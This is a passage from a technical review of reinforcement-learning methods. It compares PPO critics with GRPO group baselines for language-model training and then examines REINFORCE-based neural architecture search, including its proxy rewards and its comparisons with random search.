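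Jiang and colleagues measured this mismatch in a multi-turn search task by comparing attempts that had seen identical search results. The gap between the group baseline and the success rate from each point could grow much larger as they allowed more turns. In their training runs, GRPO became unstable at long horizons, while PPO stayed stable but learned more slowly because its critic needed time to warm up. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, derived a similar variance term for conversations, where one conversation may be close to a compromise and another close to failure by the same turn. They chose PPO because of this variance.

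When rewards also arrive during the task, GRPO's advantage for a late action includes rewards that the agent had already earned. Mishra and colleagues call this mismatch a bias. It makes the advantage wrong for the individual action, but it doesn't bias the gradient, because the earlier rewards are fixed before the agent acts. They average out, as any valid baseline does, and add only noise.

Group baselines are also hard to use when the same situation is difficult to recreate for a whole group. *EAU* (2026), which trains agents that work with users, uses PPO partly for this reason.

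### Baselines that change within a response

DeepSeek found that PPO's usual setting of $\lambda=0.95$ works badly on long reasoning. Two methods from 2025, VC-PPO and VAPO, changed how PPO uses $\lambda$.

Generalised advantage estimation needs a value of $\lambda$ both for the policy's advantages and for the critic's training target. VC-PPO, the method of Yuan, Yue and colleagues, sets the two separately, typically with $\lambda=1$ for the critic, so that it learns from the actual reward and not from its own earlier predictions. VAPO, from Yue, Yuan and colleagues, also adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $T$ of the response:

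$$\lambda(T)=1-\frac{1}{\alpha T}.$$

With this formula, the actual reward has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the first token's advantage, regardless of response length. Wei and colleagues give this weight as 0.51 for $\alpha=1.5$, 0.14 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.000045 for $\alpha=0.1$. The critic's predictions receive the remaining weight, so a small $\alpha$ means heavy bootstrapping.

Later work found other causes of unstable critics. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) keeps the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards and combines this with the two changes above. The critic can also receive a reference answer that is withheld from the policy, which adds no bias because the answer does not depend on the policy's choices. With one response per prompt, the method matched or exceeded group-based training on mathematics and rubric-graded tasks. That comparison was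 based on the number of responses and excluded the critic's computation.

*EasyPPO* (2026) traces instability to two other sources. The first is the treatment of responses that hit the length limit, and *EasyPPO* removes these from the policy's training but keeps them in the critic's. The second is that some rewards are much noisier than others and can dominate the critic's gradient, so *EasyPPO* rescales the critic's errors to allow for the noise. With both changes, training became more stable and results improved in coding, mathematics and multi-turn search.

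A program can also estimate the value of a partial response without a critic. VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues published in 2025, samples extra completions from intermediate steps and averages their rewards. This takes a lot of compute. Nine completions from each of ten steps add 90 generations for a single training response, and if the true success rate at a step is 50%, the estimate still has a standard error of 17 percentage points. For an agent, the program would also have to restore the environment at each of those steps.

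Li, Xu and colleagues proposed the optimal token baseline in 2026 for long responses. It is meant to minimize variance at each token and, like $b^*$, gives more weight to rewards that occur with large scores. Jiang and colleagues say that such baselines are rarely used because they are hard to compute. In their own analysis, they used the expected reward, which is close to the optimum when score size and reward are only loosely related.

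### When each method leads

Most comparisons of PPO with group methods used a single batch size. Ahmadian and colleagues' 2024 comparison with RLOO, for example, used one batch size per model. In November 2026, Wei and colleagues varied batch size, amount of bootstrapping and task difficulty together in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

They gave GRPO and PPO the same objective for the policy, with IcePop's masking of outlying importance ratios, so that only the advantages differed. The batch size $B$ counts all responses in an update. GRPO usually divided them into groups of 16, while PPO used one response per prompt. PPO had VC-PPO's separate $\lambda$ for the critic and VAPO's length-dependent $\lambda$ for the policy. The comparison covers three settings:

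- **Control.** Small networks learn to swing up a pendulum or make a simulated two-legged runner move forward. Episodes last 5, 25 or 200 actions, and the reward comes only at the end.
- **Mathematics.** Qwen2.5-3B trains on 10,000 problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens.
- **Terminal tasks.** Qwen3.5-4B works in a command-line environment for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests determine the reward.

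Wei and colleagues count one method as leading at a given batch size if its average score is higher by more than twice the standard error of the difference. A crossover begins at the smallest tested batch size where GRPO leads and also leads at every larger one. They call the outcome parity if the two methods are tied at the largest batch size.

The table gives average test scores for the language models, in percent.

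| Setting | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
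| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO leads GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. These batches are far smaller than those in normal use (R1-Zero took each gradient step on 512 responses), and from 1,024 upwards GRPO matches lightly bootstrapped PPO. The terminal results matter more in practice because PPO leads by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes that developers use, and GRPO catches up only at 2,048.

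Heavy bootstrapping helps only with small batches. In mathematics, PPO with $\alpha=0.1$ fell behind GRPO from a batch size of 1,024 and improved little at larger sizes. In the control tasks, GRPO led or tied at the largest batch size in 15 of 18 comparisons, but it needed larger batches to catch up when episodes were longer. On the pendulum, it overtook PPO with $\alpha=0.1$ at a batch size of 4 with 5 actions, 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200. On the simulated runner with 200 actions, lightly bootstrapped PPO still led at 65,536.

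In the control tasks, PPO without bootstrapping did almost exactly as well as PPO with $\alpha=1.5$. The critic's main contribution in these tasks was therefore a baseline that changes during the episode, which REINFORCE can use without introducing bias.

A more accurate critic also made little difference to the policy's accuracy. On mathematics problems, Wei and colleagues gave the critic the reference answer and a worked solution. At the last token, this critic explained 97% of the variance in rewards, compared with 53% for a critic given only the information available to the policy. Yet the policies trained with the two critics differed in validation accuracy by less than one percentage point at every batch size tested.

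### Noise and bias in the gradient's direction

Wei and colleagues explain the crossover by how closely each method's gradient estimate points in the direction of the true gradient. They consider only direction because common optimisers largely cancel the gradient's length. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

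$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

The alignment $c$ is the cosine between the true gradient and the method's average estimate over unlimited samples. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from one response, divided by the squared length of that average. If the average estimate has length $m$, its component along the true gradient is $cm$, but noise increases the expected squared length of a batch's estimate from $m^2$ to $m^2(1+\nu/B)$. Dividing $cm$ by the square root of this expected squared length gives the formula $c/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$.

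A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. GRPO without division by the standard deviation has $c=1$, because subtracting the group mean shortens the average gradient without turning it. On the simulated runner its noise scale was 144 for episodes of 5 actions and 4,032 for episodes of 200. At a batch size of 1,024, the expected cosines are

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+144/1024}}\approx0.94\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4032/1024}}\approx0.45.$$

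To reach 0.94 on the longer episodes, GRPO would need 28 times as many responses, about 28,700.

Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic lowers $c$, but it can lower $\nu$ as well. If PPO has the lower noise scale and leads in small batches, GRPO overtakes it at

$$B^*=\frac{r\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-r},\qquad r=\left(\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}}\right)^2.$$

Suppose PPO's critic reduces the noise scale on the longer episodes from 4,032 to 1,000 and the alignment from 1 to 0.9. At a batch size of 1,024 responses, PPO's expected cosine is 0.64 and GRPO's is 0.45. The two are equal at about 11,900 responses, and at 65,536 GRPO's is higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.89. With lighter bootstrapping, $c_{\text{PPO}}$ is closer to 1, which shrinks the denominator and moves the crossover to a larger batch.

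Longer tasks are noisier because more actions share a single reward. The scores of different actions are uncorrelated, so the expected squared length of their sum is the sum of their expected squared lengths. If each of these is at most $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of plain REINFORCE over $H$ actions is at most $CH$. This upper limit does not strictly apply to GRPO's baseline, but the measurements roughly match its linear growth with $H$. When episodes became 40 times as long, GRPO's noise scale rose 28-fold on the runner and 41-fold on the pendulum.

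To test the cosine formula, Wei and colleagues computed reference gradients at many points in training, each from about two million episodes. They estimated $c$ and $\nu$ from batches of 65,536 and used them to predict the cosine in smaller batches. The median error was 0.003 on the runner and 0.015 on the pendulum. In 90 comparisons on the runner, PPO always had lower alignment but had a lower noise scale in only 66, so an imperfect critic sometimes added bias without reducing noise.

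### What the critic costs

Training a critic takes computation that could instead be used to generate more responses. On the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 scored 33.8% after an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO with a batch size of 512 scored 32.9% after 342. The PPO figure excludes the roughly 50 GPU-hours spent pretraining the critic, which several runs shared. Even with those hours included, PPO used less than half as much computation as GRPO. At a batch size of 2,048, where the scores were level, GRPO used 18–29% less computation than PPO.

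The critic is more useful when responses take more compute to generate. Generation accounted for about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time on the terminal tasks. The estimates exclude the processors that run the agents' environments. Use of these processors grows with the number of attempts, so including it would further favour PPO's smaller batches.

The experiments' design limits how far these results apply. Wei and colleagues used one starting model for each kind of language task and did not vary the critic's size. The terminal runs had one random seed, so the standard errors cover variation between evaluations but not between training runs. PPO led in all four comparisons at the two smaller batch sizes, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The terminal tasks also differ from the mathematics problems in many ways besides length, so the later parity there can't be attributed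 to length alone. Wei and colleagues compared the gradient's direction with training outcomes only in the control tasks.

GRPO may also have been at a disadvantage on the terminal tasks. Wei and colleagues excluded groups with identical rewards from the loss without drawing replacements, so GRPO learned from fewer responses than the full batch contained. *DAPO* had found that replacing such groups was its most valuable change.

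### One response per prompt

A critic makes it possible to train on a single response per prompt, which suits systems that generate and train at the same time. If seven of eight attempts finish in an hour and the last takes ten, GRPO has to hold the first seven for nine hours while the policy changes. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this delay in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SAO, uses each response as soon as it is complete. It masks outlying importance ratios much as IcePop does, and it changes how the critic learns in four ways:

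- They pretrain the critic on a large amount of data, because poor early predictions hold the policy back.
- They update the critic twice for every update of the policy, so that it keeps up with the policy's changes.
- They freeze the critic's attention layers, where most of its unstable gradients arose.
- They skip text that the environment produces, such as the output of a command, when computing advantages.

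The last change is to how SAO computes the one-step differences between the critic's predictions. The token after an action normally belongs to the environment's reply, such as a command's output, which the policy did not write. SAO skips the reply and compares the prediction at the last token of one action with the prediction at the first token of the next, so the critic never has to make a prediction partway through the reply.

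Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with a Python tool and, separately, on software repair. Each batch had 128 responses, which came from 128 prompts with SAO and 16 prompts with GRPO. The table compares SAO with a version of GRPO that uses the same masking.

| Test | GRPO with masking | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT November 2025 | 84.0% | 88.3% |
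| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 27.0% | 29.8% |

SAO is ahead on every test, though the gap on AIME is about one problem out of 30. The two methods performed alike for roughly the first 400 steps. The comparison used a batch size of 128, the same size at which Wei and colleagues found that a critic helped on agent tasks, so it doesn't show that SAO would keep its lead in much larger batches.

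The critic's training strongly affected the results. With only one critic update per policy update, accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 74.8% to 69.8%. Training all the critic's layers hardly changed accuracy on BeyondAIME but reduced it on AIME from 97.3% to 90.6%. VAPO without the masking collapsed after about 90 steps. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt, the policy reached 79.8% on AIME and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, close to its scores of 80.4% and 53.3% before reinforcement learning.

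Another experiment compared a critic that evaluates each token with two versions that evaluate whole turns. After 400 steps, the token-level critic scored 89.8% on AIME and 66.8% on BeyondAIME, compared with 87.3% and 62.8% for the better turn-level version. Assigning credit more finely within a turn therefore seems to help, at least when the critic is trained well.

In another experiment, a judge rewarded short pieces of writing in one style and later switched to another. The policy could try each prompt only once, as it would with real users. It adapted quickly to each switch when trained with a critic, but slowly when the baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the old preference.

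The Chinese company Z.ai adopted this approach for GLM-5.2, an open model with about 750 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues, two of whom did the work as interns at Z.ai, say the company used SAO to train the model on agent tasks. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also reports that Z.ai moved from GRPO to PPO with a critic, but gives a different reason. GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that the team had to divide each attempt into pieces and could not easily average pieces from different attempts.

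Context compaction splits an agent's attempt at a task into pieces, because an agent running out of context replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. SemiAnalysis lists SAO "with compaction" among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor. Two attempts at the same task may be compacted at different points and into different summaries, so a group baseline has no natural way to match their pieces. *CompactionRL* (2026) uses PPO for such attempts, trains the summaries on the same final reward as the actions, and carries advantage estimates across the compaction points. It improved results on software and terminal tasks, although assigning credit across the pieces remains approximate.

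Z.ai's decision shows that a critic is practical at this scale and solves problems that arise with long, uneven attempts. None of these accounts compares GLM-5.2 with a version trained without a critic, so they don't show how much the critic adds to the finished model.

### Batch size and group size

Adding a critic or enlarging the batch can reduce gradient noise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied larger batches in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO on 4,853 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem and 64 to 4,096 problems per step. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size.

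With 64 to 1,024 problems per step, or 512 to 8,192 responses, accuracy depended almost entirely on the total number of responses the policy had trained on, so a few large batches worked as well as many small ones. This did not hold at 2,048 and 4,096 problems per step.

The cosine formula suggests why the square-root rule works. When $B$ is much smaller than $\nu$, the expected cosine is about $c\sqrt{B/\nu}$. The optimiser's step also grows with $\sqrt B$ because the rule raises the learning rate, so progress per step is proportional to $B$ and progress per response stays constant. Once $B$ is well above $\nu$, the cosine hardly rises and extra responses are partly wasted.

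The learning rate had to change with the batch size. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems without changing the learning rate, the policy needed 67% more responses to reach the same accuracy. Wei and colleagues used one policy learning rate for all batch sizes in their language-model runs, so both of their methods might have scored higher in large batches with a better learning rate.

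Larger batches can save time even on the same hardware. A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, and a larger batch lets each read serve more responses. In a PPO system, Li and colleagues generated text 2.29 times as fast after quadrupling the batch size. With GRPO, larger batches and a retuned learning rate cut the time needed to reach a given accuracy by up to 29%. For mathematics, a team with enough hardware can therefore get much of the benefit of a critic from a larger batch. Agent tasks may be different because they are noisier and each extra attempt uses more resources.

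Li and colleagues also tested whether the number of problems or the total number of responses matters more. They compared 128 problems with eight responses each to 64 problems with 16 responses each, then doubled the number of problems in both cases. Runs with the same total number of responses learned at nearly the same rate, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that results changed little across group sizes from 4 to 128.

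Their sampling method favoured problems that the policy solved about half the time, and their counts included only responses from groups with mixed results. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight have identical rewards, so smaller groups waste very few responses. At 5%, 66% of groups of eight and 44% of groups of 16 contain only wrong responses. Group size could therefore matter more on hard problems, particularly if the count includes discarded groups.

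## Architecture search: REINFORCE with a cheap substitute for the real reward

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. A program proposes an architecture, measures how well a network with that architecture performs, and uses the result to propose better ones. The field's first widely noticed success, in 2016, used REINFORCE. The main obstacle was the compute needed to measure the reward, whereas in hard attention it had been gradient noise. Measuring one architecture properly means training a whole network, so researchers replaced the real reward with substitutes that took less and less compute. Some of these ranked architectures so poorly that a trained search did little better than random choice.

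### Zoph and Le's controller

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes a network as a string of tokens and trains a second network, the controller, to write the string. The controller is a recurrent network with two layers of 35 units each. For each layer of the proposed network, it samples a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters. Each choice becomes the input for the next, as when a language model generates text. The controller is the policy, and a finished architecture corresponds to a language model's response.

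The main task was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. For each sampled architecture, the program trained a network for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, and tested it on 5,000 images held out for validation. If $\mathrm{acc}_e$ is the validation accuracy after epoch $e$, the reward was

$$R=\Big(\max_{46\le e\le 50}\mathrm{acc}_e\Big)^3.$$

Cubing gives more weight to differences between good networks. An improvement from 50% to 51% adds 0.008 to the reward, while one from 90% to 91% adds 0.025.

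The controller learned by REINFORCE from batches of eight architectures. Its baseline was a moving average of earlier rewards, as in hard attention for captions. This baseline ignores differences in difficulty, but that matters less here because the controller always works on the same task.

The search trained 12,800 architectures, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the search took 28 days, though the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks. At 28 days, each reward took 1.75 GPU-days on average.

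Zoph and Le then took the architecture with the best validation accuracy, tuned its training settings and trained it to convergence. With extra filters, it had a test error of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar network designed by people. They also searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies at every word, using Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The reward for each cell was $80/(\text{validation perplexity})^2$ after 35 epochs. The best cell reached a test perplexity of 62.4, down from the previous record of 66.0.

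### Three ways to cut the cost

Even these rewards were proxies, because each candidate trained for only 35 or 50 epochs, while the final network trained to convergence. A short schedule favours architectures that learn quickly, which are not always the most accurate after full training.

A small dataset can also stand in for a large one. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues wanted a classifier for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, but they searched on CIFAR-10, whose images are smaller. So that the result would transfer to ImageNet, they had the controller design only two small building blocks, called cells, and people decided how many copies of each to stack. The controller made 50 choices per architecture, and they trained it with PPO instead of REINFORCE. The search took four days on 500 GPUs.

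They then built a larger network, NASNet, from the best cells and trained it on ImageNet from scratch. It reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 percentage points above the best published network designed by people. The cells therefore transferred well, but they may not have been the best ones for ImageNet, since a cell that suits 32-by-32-pixel images may not suit images ten times as wide. *ProxylessNAS* (2018) later searched directly on the target dataset and hardware instead of using a proxy.

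The largest saving came from sharing weights. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, noted that earlier searches trained each network only to measure its accuracy and then threw its weights away. Their method, ENAS, stores one large network that contains every possible architecture as a part. Two architectures that use the same operation in the same place also use the same weights there. The program alternates between two phases:

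1. It holds the controller fixed and trains the shared weights for one pass through the training data, sampling an architecture for each minibatch.
2. It holds the weights fixed and trains the controller for about 2,000 steps, using REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline and an entropy bonus.

For image classification, the reward is the sampled architecture's accuracy on a single minibatch of validation images, using the current shared weights. At the end, the program samples several architectures, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains it from scratch. On CIFAR-10, this network had a test error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for a NASNet of similar size.

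| Search | What the reward measured | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Cubed validation accuracy after 50 epochs | 800 GPUs, up to 28 days |
| Zoph and colleagues | Validation accuracy of a small network on CIFAR-10 | 500 GPUs, 4 days |
| Pham and colleagues | Accuracy on one minibatch, with shared weights | 1 GPU, under 16 hours |

The ENAS reward differs from final accuracy in two ways. First, it is noisy because it is measured on a single minibatch. With 128 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, though this noise averages out over many steps. Second, the shared weights introduce a bias that does not average out. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that the weights have to work for an average of all the sampled architectures, so no single architecture performs as well as it could with its own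 weights. An architecture that loses little from sharing weights can earn a higher reward than a better one that loses a lot. The controller can make this bias worse, because architectures that it often samples also get better-trained weights.

### Comparisons with random search

If most architectures in the search space are good, a search can return a good network without having learned anything. The natural control is to sample architectures at random from that space and keep the best.

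Zoph and Le ran such a control on Penn Treebank, and their controller found better cells than random search did. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues found that random search was only slightly worse than reinforcement learning for the NASNet cells, which they took as a sign that their search space was well constructed. Pham and colleagues used a much weaker control, training only one random architecture from each search space, whereas a random search would keep the best of many. On CIFAR-10, their random cells had an error of 6.77%, compared with 3.54% for the cells ENAS found under the same training settings.

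Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested two versions of random search more fairly in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. One used early stopping, training hundreds of random architectures for one epoch, keeping the best quarter and training those four times as long, and so on up to 300 epochs. The other trained shared weights on random architectures, then used those weights to pick the best of several thousand. They compared both with ENAS and with DARTS, which replaces the sampled choice of operation with a weighted mixture of all the options, much as soft attention does for image regions.

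| Method | Penn Treebank, test perplexity | CIFAR-10, test error |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, new run | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search, shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |

Random search with shared weights had the lowest perplexity and came close to DARTS on images. The ENAS figure for CIFAR-10 is its best result, while the others are averages over ten training runs. The best run for random search with early stopping had a 2.85% error, slightly lower than ENAS. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce the ENAS perplexity of 56.3, and the same cell scored 58.6 with the DARTS training code.

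Their own method's results also varied. When they repeated the shared-weight search on Penn Treebank with new random seeds, perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, a difference larger than most of the gaps in the table. Most papers at the time reported a single search.

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, repeated each search ten times and compared the results with ten architectures drawn at random. They trained every architecture in full. On Penn Treebank, the ENAS cells averaged a validation perplexity of 59.9 and the random cells 60.1. On CIFAR-10, ENAS had a very small but statistically significant lead of about 0.3 percentage points.

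These results could mean that nearly every architecture in the space is good, or that the search fails to find the better ones. To find out which, Yu and colleagues used NASBench-101, a public table with the accuracy of 423,624 small image networks, each trained separately. The space contained much better architectures than ENAS found. Its best architecture from ten runs ranked 96,939th, so about 23% of the space was better. Ten random picks would include at least one architecture from that 23% with probability $1 - 0.77^{10}$, or about 93%.

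### How well the cheap rewards ranked architectures

A controller needs a reward that puts architectures in the right order, even if the values themselves are too low. Researchers usually measure this with Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of architectures, they check whether the cheap reward and full training agree on which is better. With $C$ pairs in agreement and $D$ in disagreement,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

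Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. The share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

Architectures can rank very differently after short and long training. Li and Talwalkar trained four architectures found by DARTS for 100 and then for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10. The architecture with the lowest error after 100 epochs (7.51%) had the highest after 600 (3.05%). Only two of the six pairs kept their order, so $\tau$ is −0.33. But four architectures are a small sample, and these were hard to rank because each had already won a search. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) found much better agreement between shorter and longer training in a search for networks that label every pixel of an image. Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, was 0.90 for 20 random architectures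 and 0.73 for 20 from the trained controller. The controller's architectures may be harder to rank because they are closer in quality. If so, a proxy can become less reliable as the search improves.

Shared weights did worse. For a space of 32 recurrent cells, Yu and colleagues trained each cell separately ten times and compared the resulting ranking with the shared-weight ranking. The average $\tau$ over ten runs was −0.004. For NASBench image networks, it was 0.441 in the smallest space and 0.195 in the largest, where architectures share more weights. A $\tau$ of 0.195 means that about 60% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. *SGAS* (2019) reports $\tau$ values of 0.16 and −0.29 for two versions of DARTS.

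The rankings are also unstable. *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) ranked 10,000 architectures with one set of shared weights, trained the weights for 12 more steps and ranked the architectures again. The two rankings had a $\tau$ of 0.547, so 23% of pairs had switched order. In one run in *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), agreement with the true ranking moved between 0.1 and 0.7 during the last ten epochs, so the measured quality of the proxy depended heavily on when training stopped.

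Some forms of weight sharing perform better. Yu and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment on CIFAR-10 that found a strong correlation when the large network was trained by randomly dropping parts of it. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021) used more than 700 GPU-days to compare training settings and found that some neglected ones, such as the number of epochs, strongly affected the final result.

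Yu and colleagues then tested REINFORCE separately from weight sharing by keeping the ENAS controller but replacing the shared-weight reward with the true accuracies from NASBench. The average accuracy of the architectures it found rose from 91.8% to 93.5%, and the probability that its best architecture would beat ten random picks rose from 0.07 to 0.90. The controller could learn to search, but the shared-weight reward had ranked architectures incorrectly.

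### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) compared three search methods without shared weights. Its evolutionary method keeps a population of 100 trained networks. At each step, it draws 25 of them at random, copies the most accurate with one small change, trains the copy and discards the oldest network in the population. The search uses no gradient, so it needs neither a score function nor a baseline.

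After tuning evolution and reinforcement learning separately, Real and colleagues ran both methods and random search five times each in the NASNet search space. Each run trained 20,000 small networks for 25 epochs on CIFAR-10, which took about seven days on 450 GPUs. Evolution found accurate networks sooner, but reinforcement learning had caught up by the end, and both did better than random search. Real and colleagues then enlarged the best networks and trained them for 600 epochs. The evolved networks were as accurate as those from reinforcement learning and needed less computation to classify an image.

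Learned search therefore had an advantage when each network had its own weights, even with short training. The advantage did not require REINFORCE or another policy gradient, since a simple evolutionary method did at least as well.

### Rewards that combine accuracy and speed

A network for a mobile phone has to be fast as well as accurate. Earlier searches often estimated speed by counting arithmetic operations, which predicts running time poorly. *MnasNet* (2018) instead ran each candidate on real phones and included the measured latency in the reward. Its network reached 75.2% accuracy on ImageNet and took 78 milliseconds per image.

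Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, examined the two versions of this reward. With accuracy $Q$, latency $T$, target latency $T_0$ and a negative constant $\beta$, the first is

$$r=Q\left(\frac{T}{T_0}\right)^{\beta}.$$

At $\beta=-0.07$, doubling the latency multiplies the reward by 0.95. A network that takes twice as long as one with 75% accuracy needs about 78.7% accuracy to receive the same reward.

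Since $(T/T_0)^\beta=T_0^{-\beta}\,T^\beta$, changing the target $T_0$ multiplies every reward by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged. Only $\beta$ determines the trade-off, and the best network's latency also depends on the search space and the training settings. Bender and colleagues typically had to run seven searches with different values of $\beta$ to get near their target. Even with $\beta$ fixed at −0.07, five identical searches returned networks with latencies from 74 to 82 milliseconds.

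The second version applies the penalty only above the target and gives no bonus below it. This should favour the most accurate network that meets the target, but REINFORCE maximises the average reward over everything the controller samples. With a large penalty, that average is highest when the controller samples networks well below the target, so that few exceed it. In the experiments, the samples clustered around 75 milliseconds for a target of about 85.

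Their own system, TuNAS, uses an absolute-value penalty:

$$r=Q+\beta\left|\frac{T}{T_0}-1\right|.$$

At $\beta=-0.1$, a network 10% slower or faster than the target loses as much reward as it would from a drop of one percentage point in accuracy. Penalising fast networks makes sense only if slower networks are usually more accurate, because a network much faster than the target could then have been made slower and more accurate. An unusually fast and accurate network would get too low a reward.

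The new reward made the result much less sensitive to $\beta$. With a target of 84 milliseconds, the average latency of the sampled networks stayed between 83 and 84 for values of $\beta$ from −0.05 to −1. At −0.02 the penalty was too weak, and the average was 104.

The final network could still be 8 milliseconds faster than the average sample, because the program builds it from the most probable option for each choice. Raising the controller's learning rate during the search corrected this, because by the end the controller had put most of its probability on one architecture. In a direct comparison, the old reward produced networks with 74.8% test accuracy at 79.5 milliseconds, and the new reward produced networks with 75.0% at 84.1 milliseconds. The trade-off between accuracy and speed was about the same, but TuNAS came close to the target without the tuning that required seven times as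 much computation.

### TuNAS against random search

Bender and colleagues also argued that most of the negative results came from small datasets and tightly restricted search spaces, so they tested TuNAS on ImageNet in three spaces of increasing size. TuNAS trains its controller with REINFORCE and, like ENAS, computes its accuracy reward using shared weights. As a control, they drew random architectures within one millisecond of the target latency, trained each separately for 90 epochs and kept the best. The table gives validation accuracy in percent.

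| Architectures in the space | Random, best of 50 | Random, best of 250 | TuNAS | Existing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $10^{21}$ | 75.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| About $10^{28}$ | 74.6 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| About $10^{43}$ | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

The TuNAS figures are averages over five searches, which varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. TuNAS's lead over the best of 250 random networks grew from 0.7 points in the smallest search space to 1.7 in the largest. A TuNAS search took 8 to 13 hours on 32 processor cores, while training 250 networks on the same hardware would take about 425 hours.

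This is good evidence that a controller trained on shared-weight rewards can beat plain random search on a realistic task. Bender and colleagues did not test Li and Talwalkar's stronger versions of random search, which use early stopping or shared weights, so the comparison does not show how much the controller adds to weight sharing. TuNAS also matched but did not beat the existing networks in the last column.

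Part of its success came from a better proxy. During the first quarter of the search, the controller does not learn, and the program randomly switches on extra operations and filters so that all the shared weights get enough training. In the middle-sized space, this change raised validation accuracy from 75.8% to 76.4%.

### Giving the search the right amount of credit

Bender and colleagues also show how easily a well-designed search space can be mistaken for a successful search. Their smallest space used filter counts copied almost exactly from an earlier, more compute-intensive search. When they replaced these with a simple doubling rule and searched again, test accuracy fell from 75.0% to between 73.5% and 74.0%. In that space, the copied filter counts added at least as much accuracy as the search's one-point lead over random search.

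Training settings can have a similar effect. The published accuracies of MnasNet and MobileNetV2, an older network designed by people, differ by 2.5 points. When Bender and colleagues trained both with the same settings, the gap was 1.2 points, so about half of the apparent gain from architecture search had come from better training.

A sound evaluation therefore needs several controls. Before a search, researchers can train a sample of architectures in full and check that the substitute reward ranks them correctly. The sample should include strong architectures, because the controller will mostly be choosing among those. Researchers should also repeat the whole search with different seeds and compare it with random search in the same space, using the same training settings and a similar amount of computation. Li and Talwalkar suggested reporting how much more computation random search would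 need to reach the same result. They also asked for ablations, which change one component at a time, as Yu and colleagues did when they replaced only the reward.

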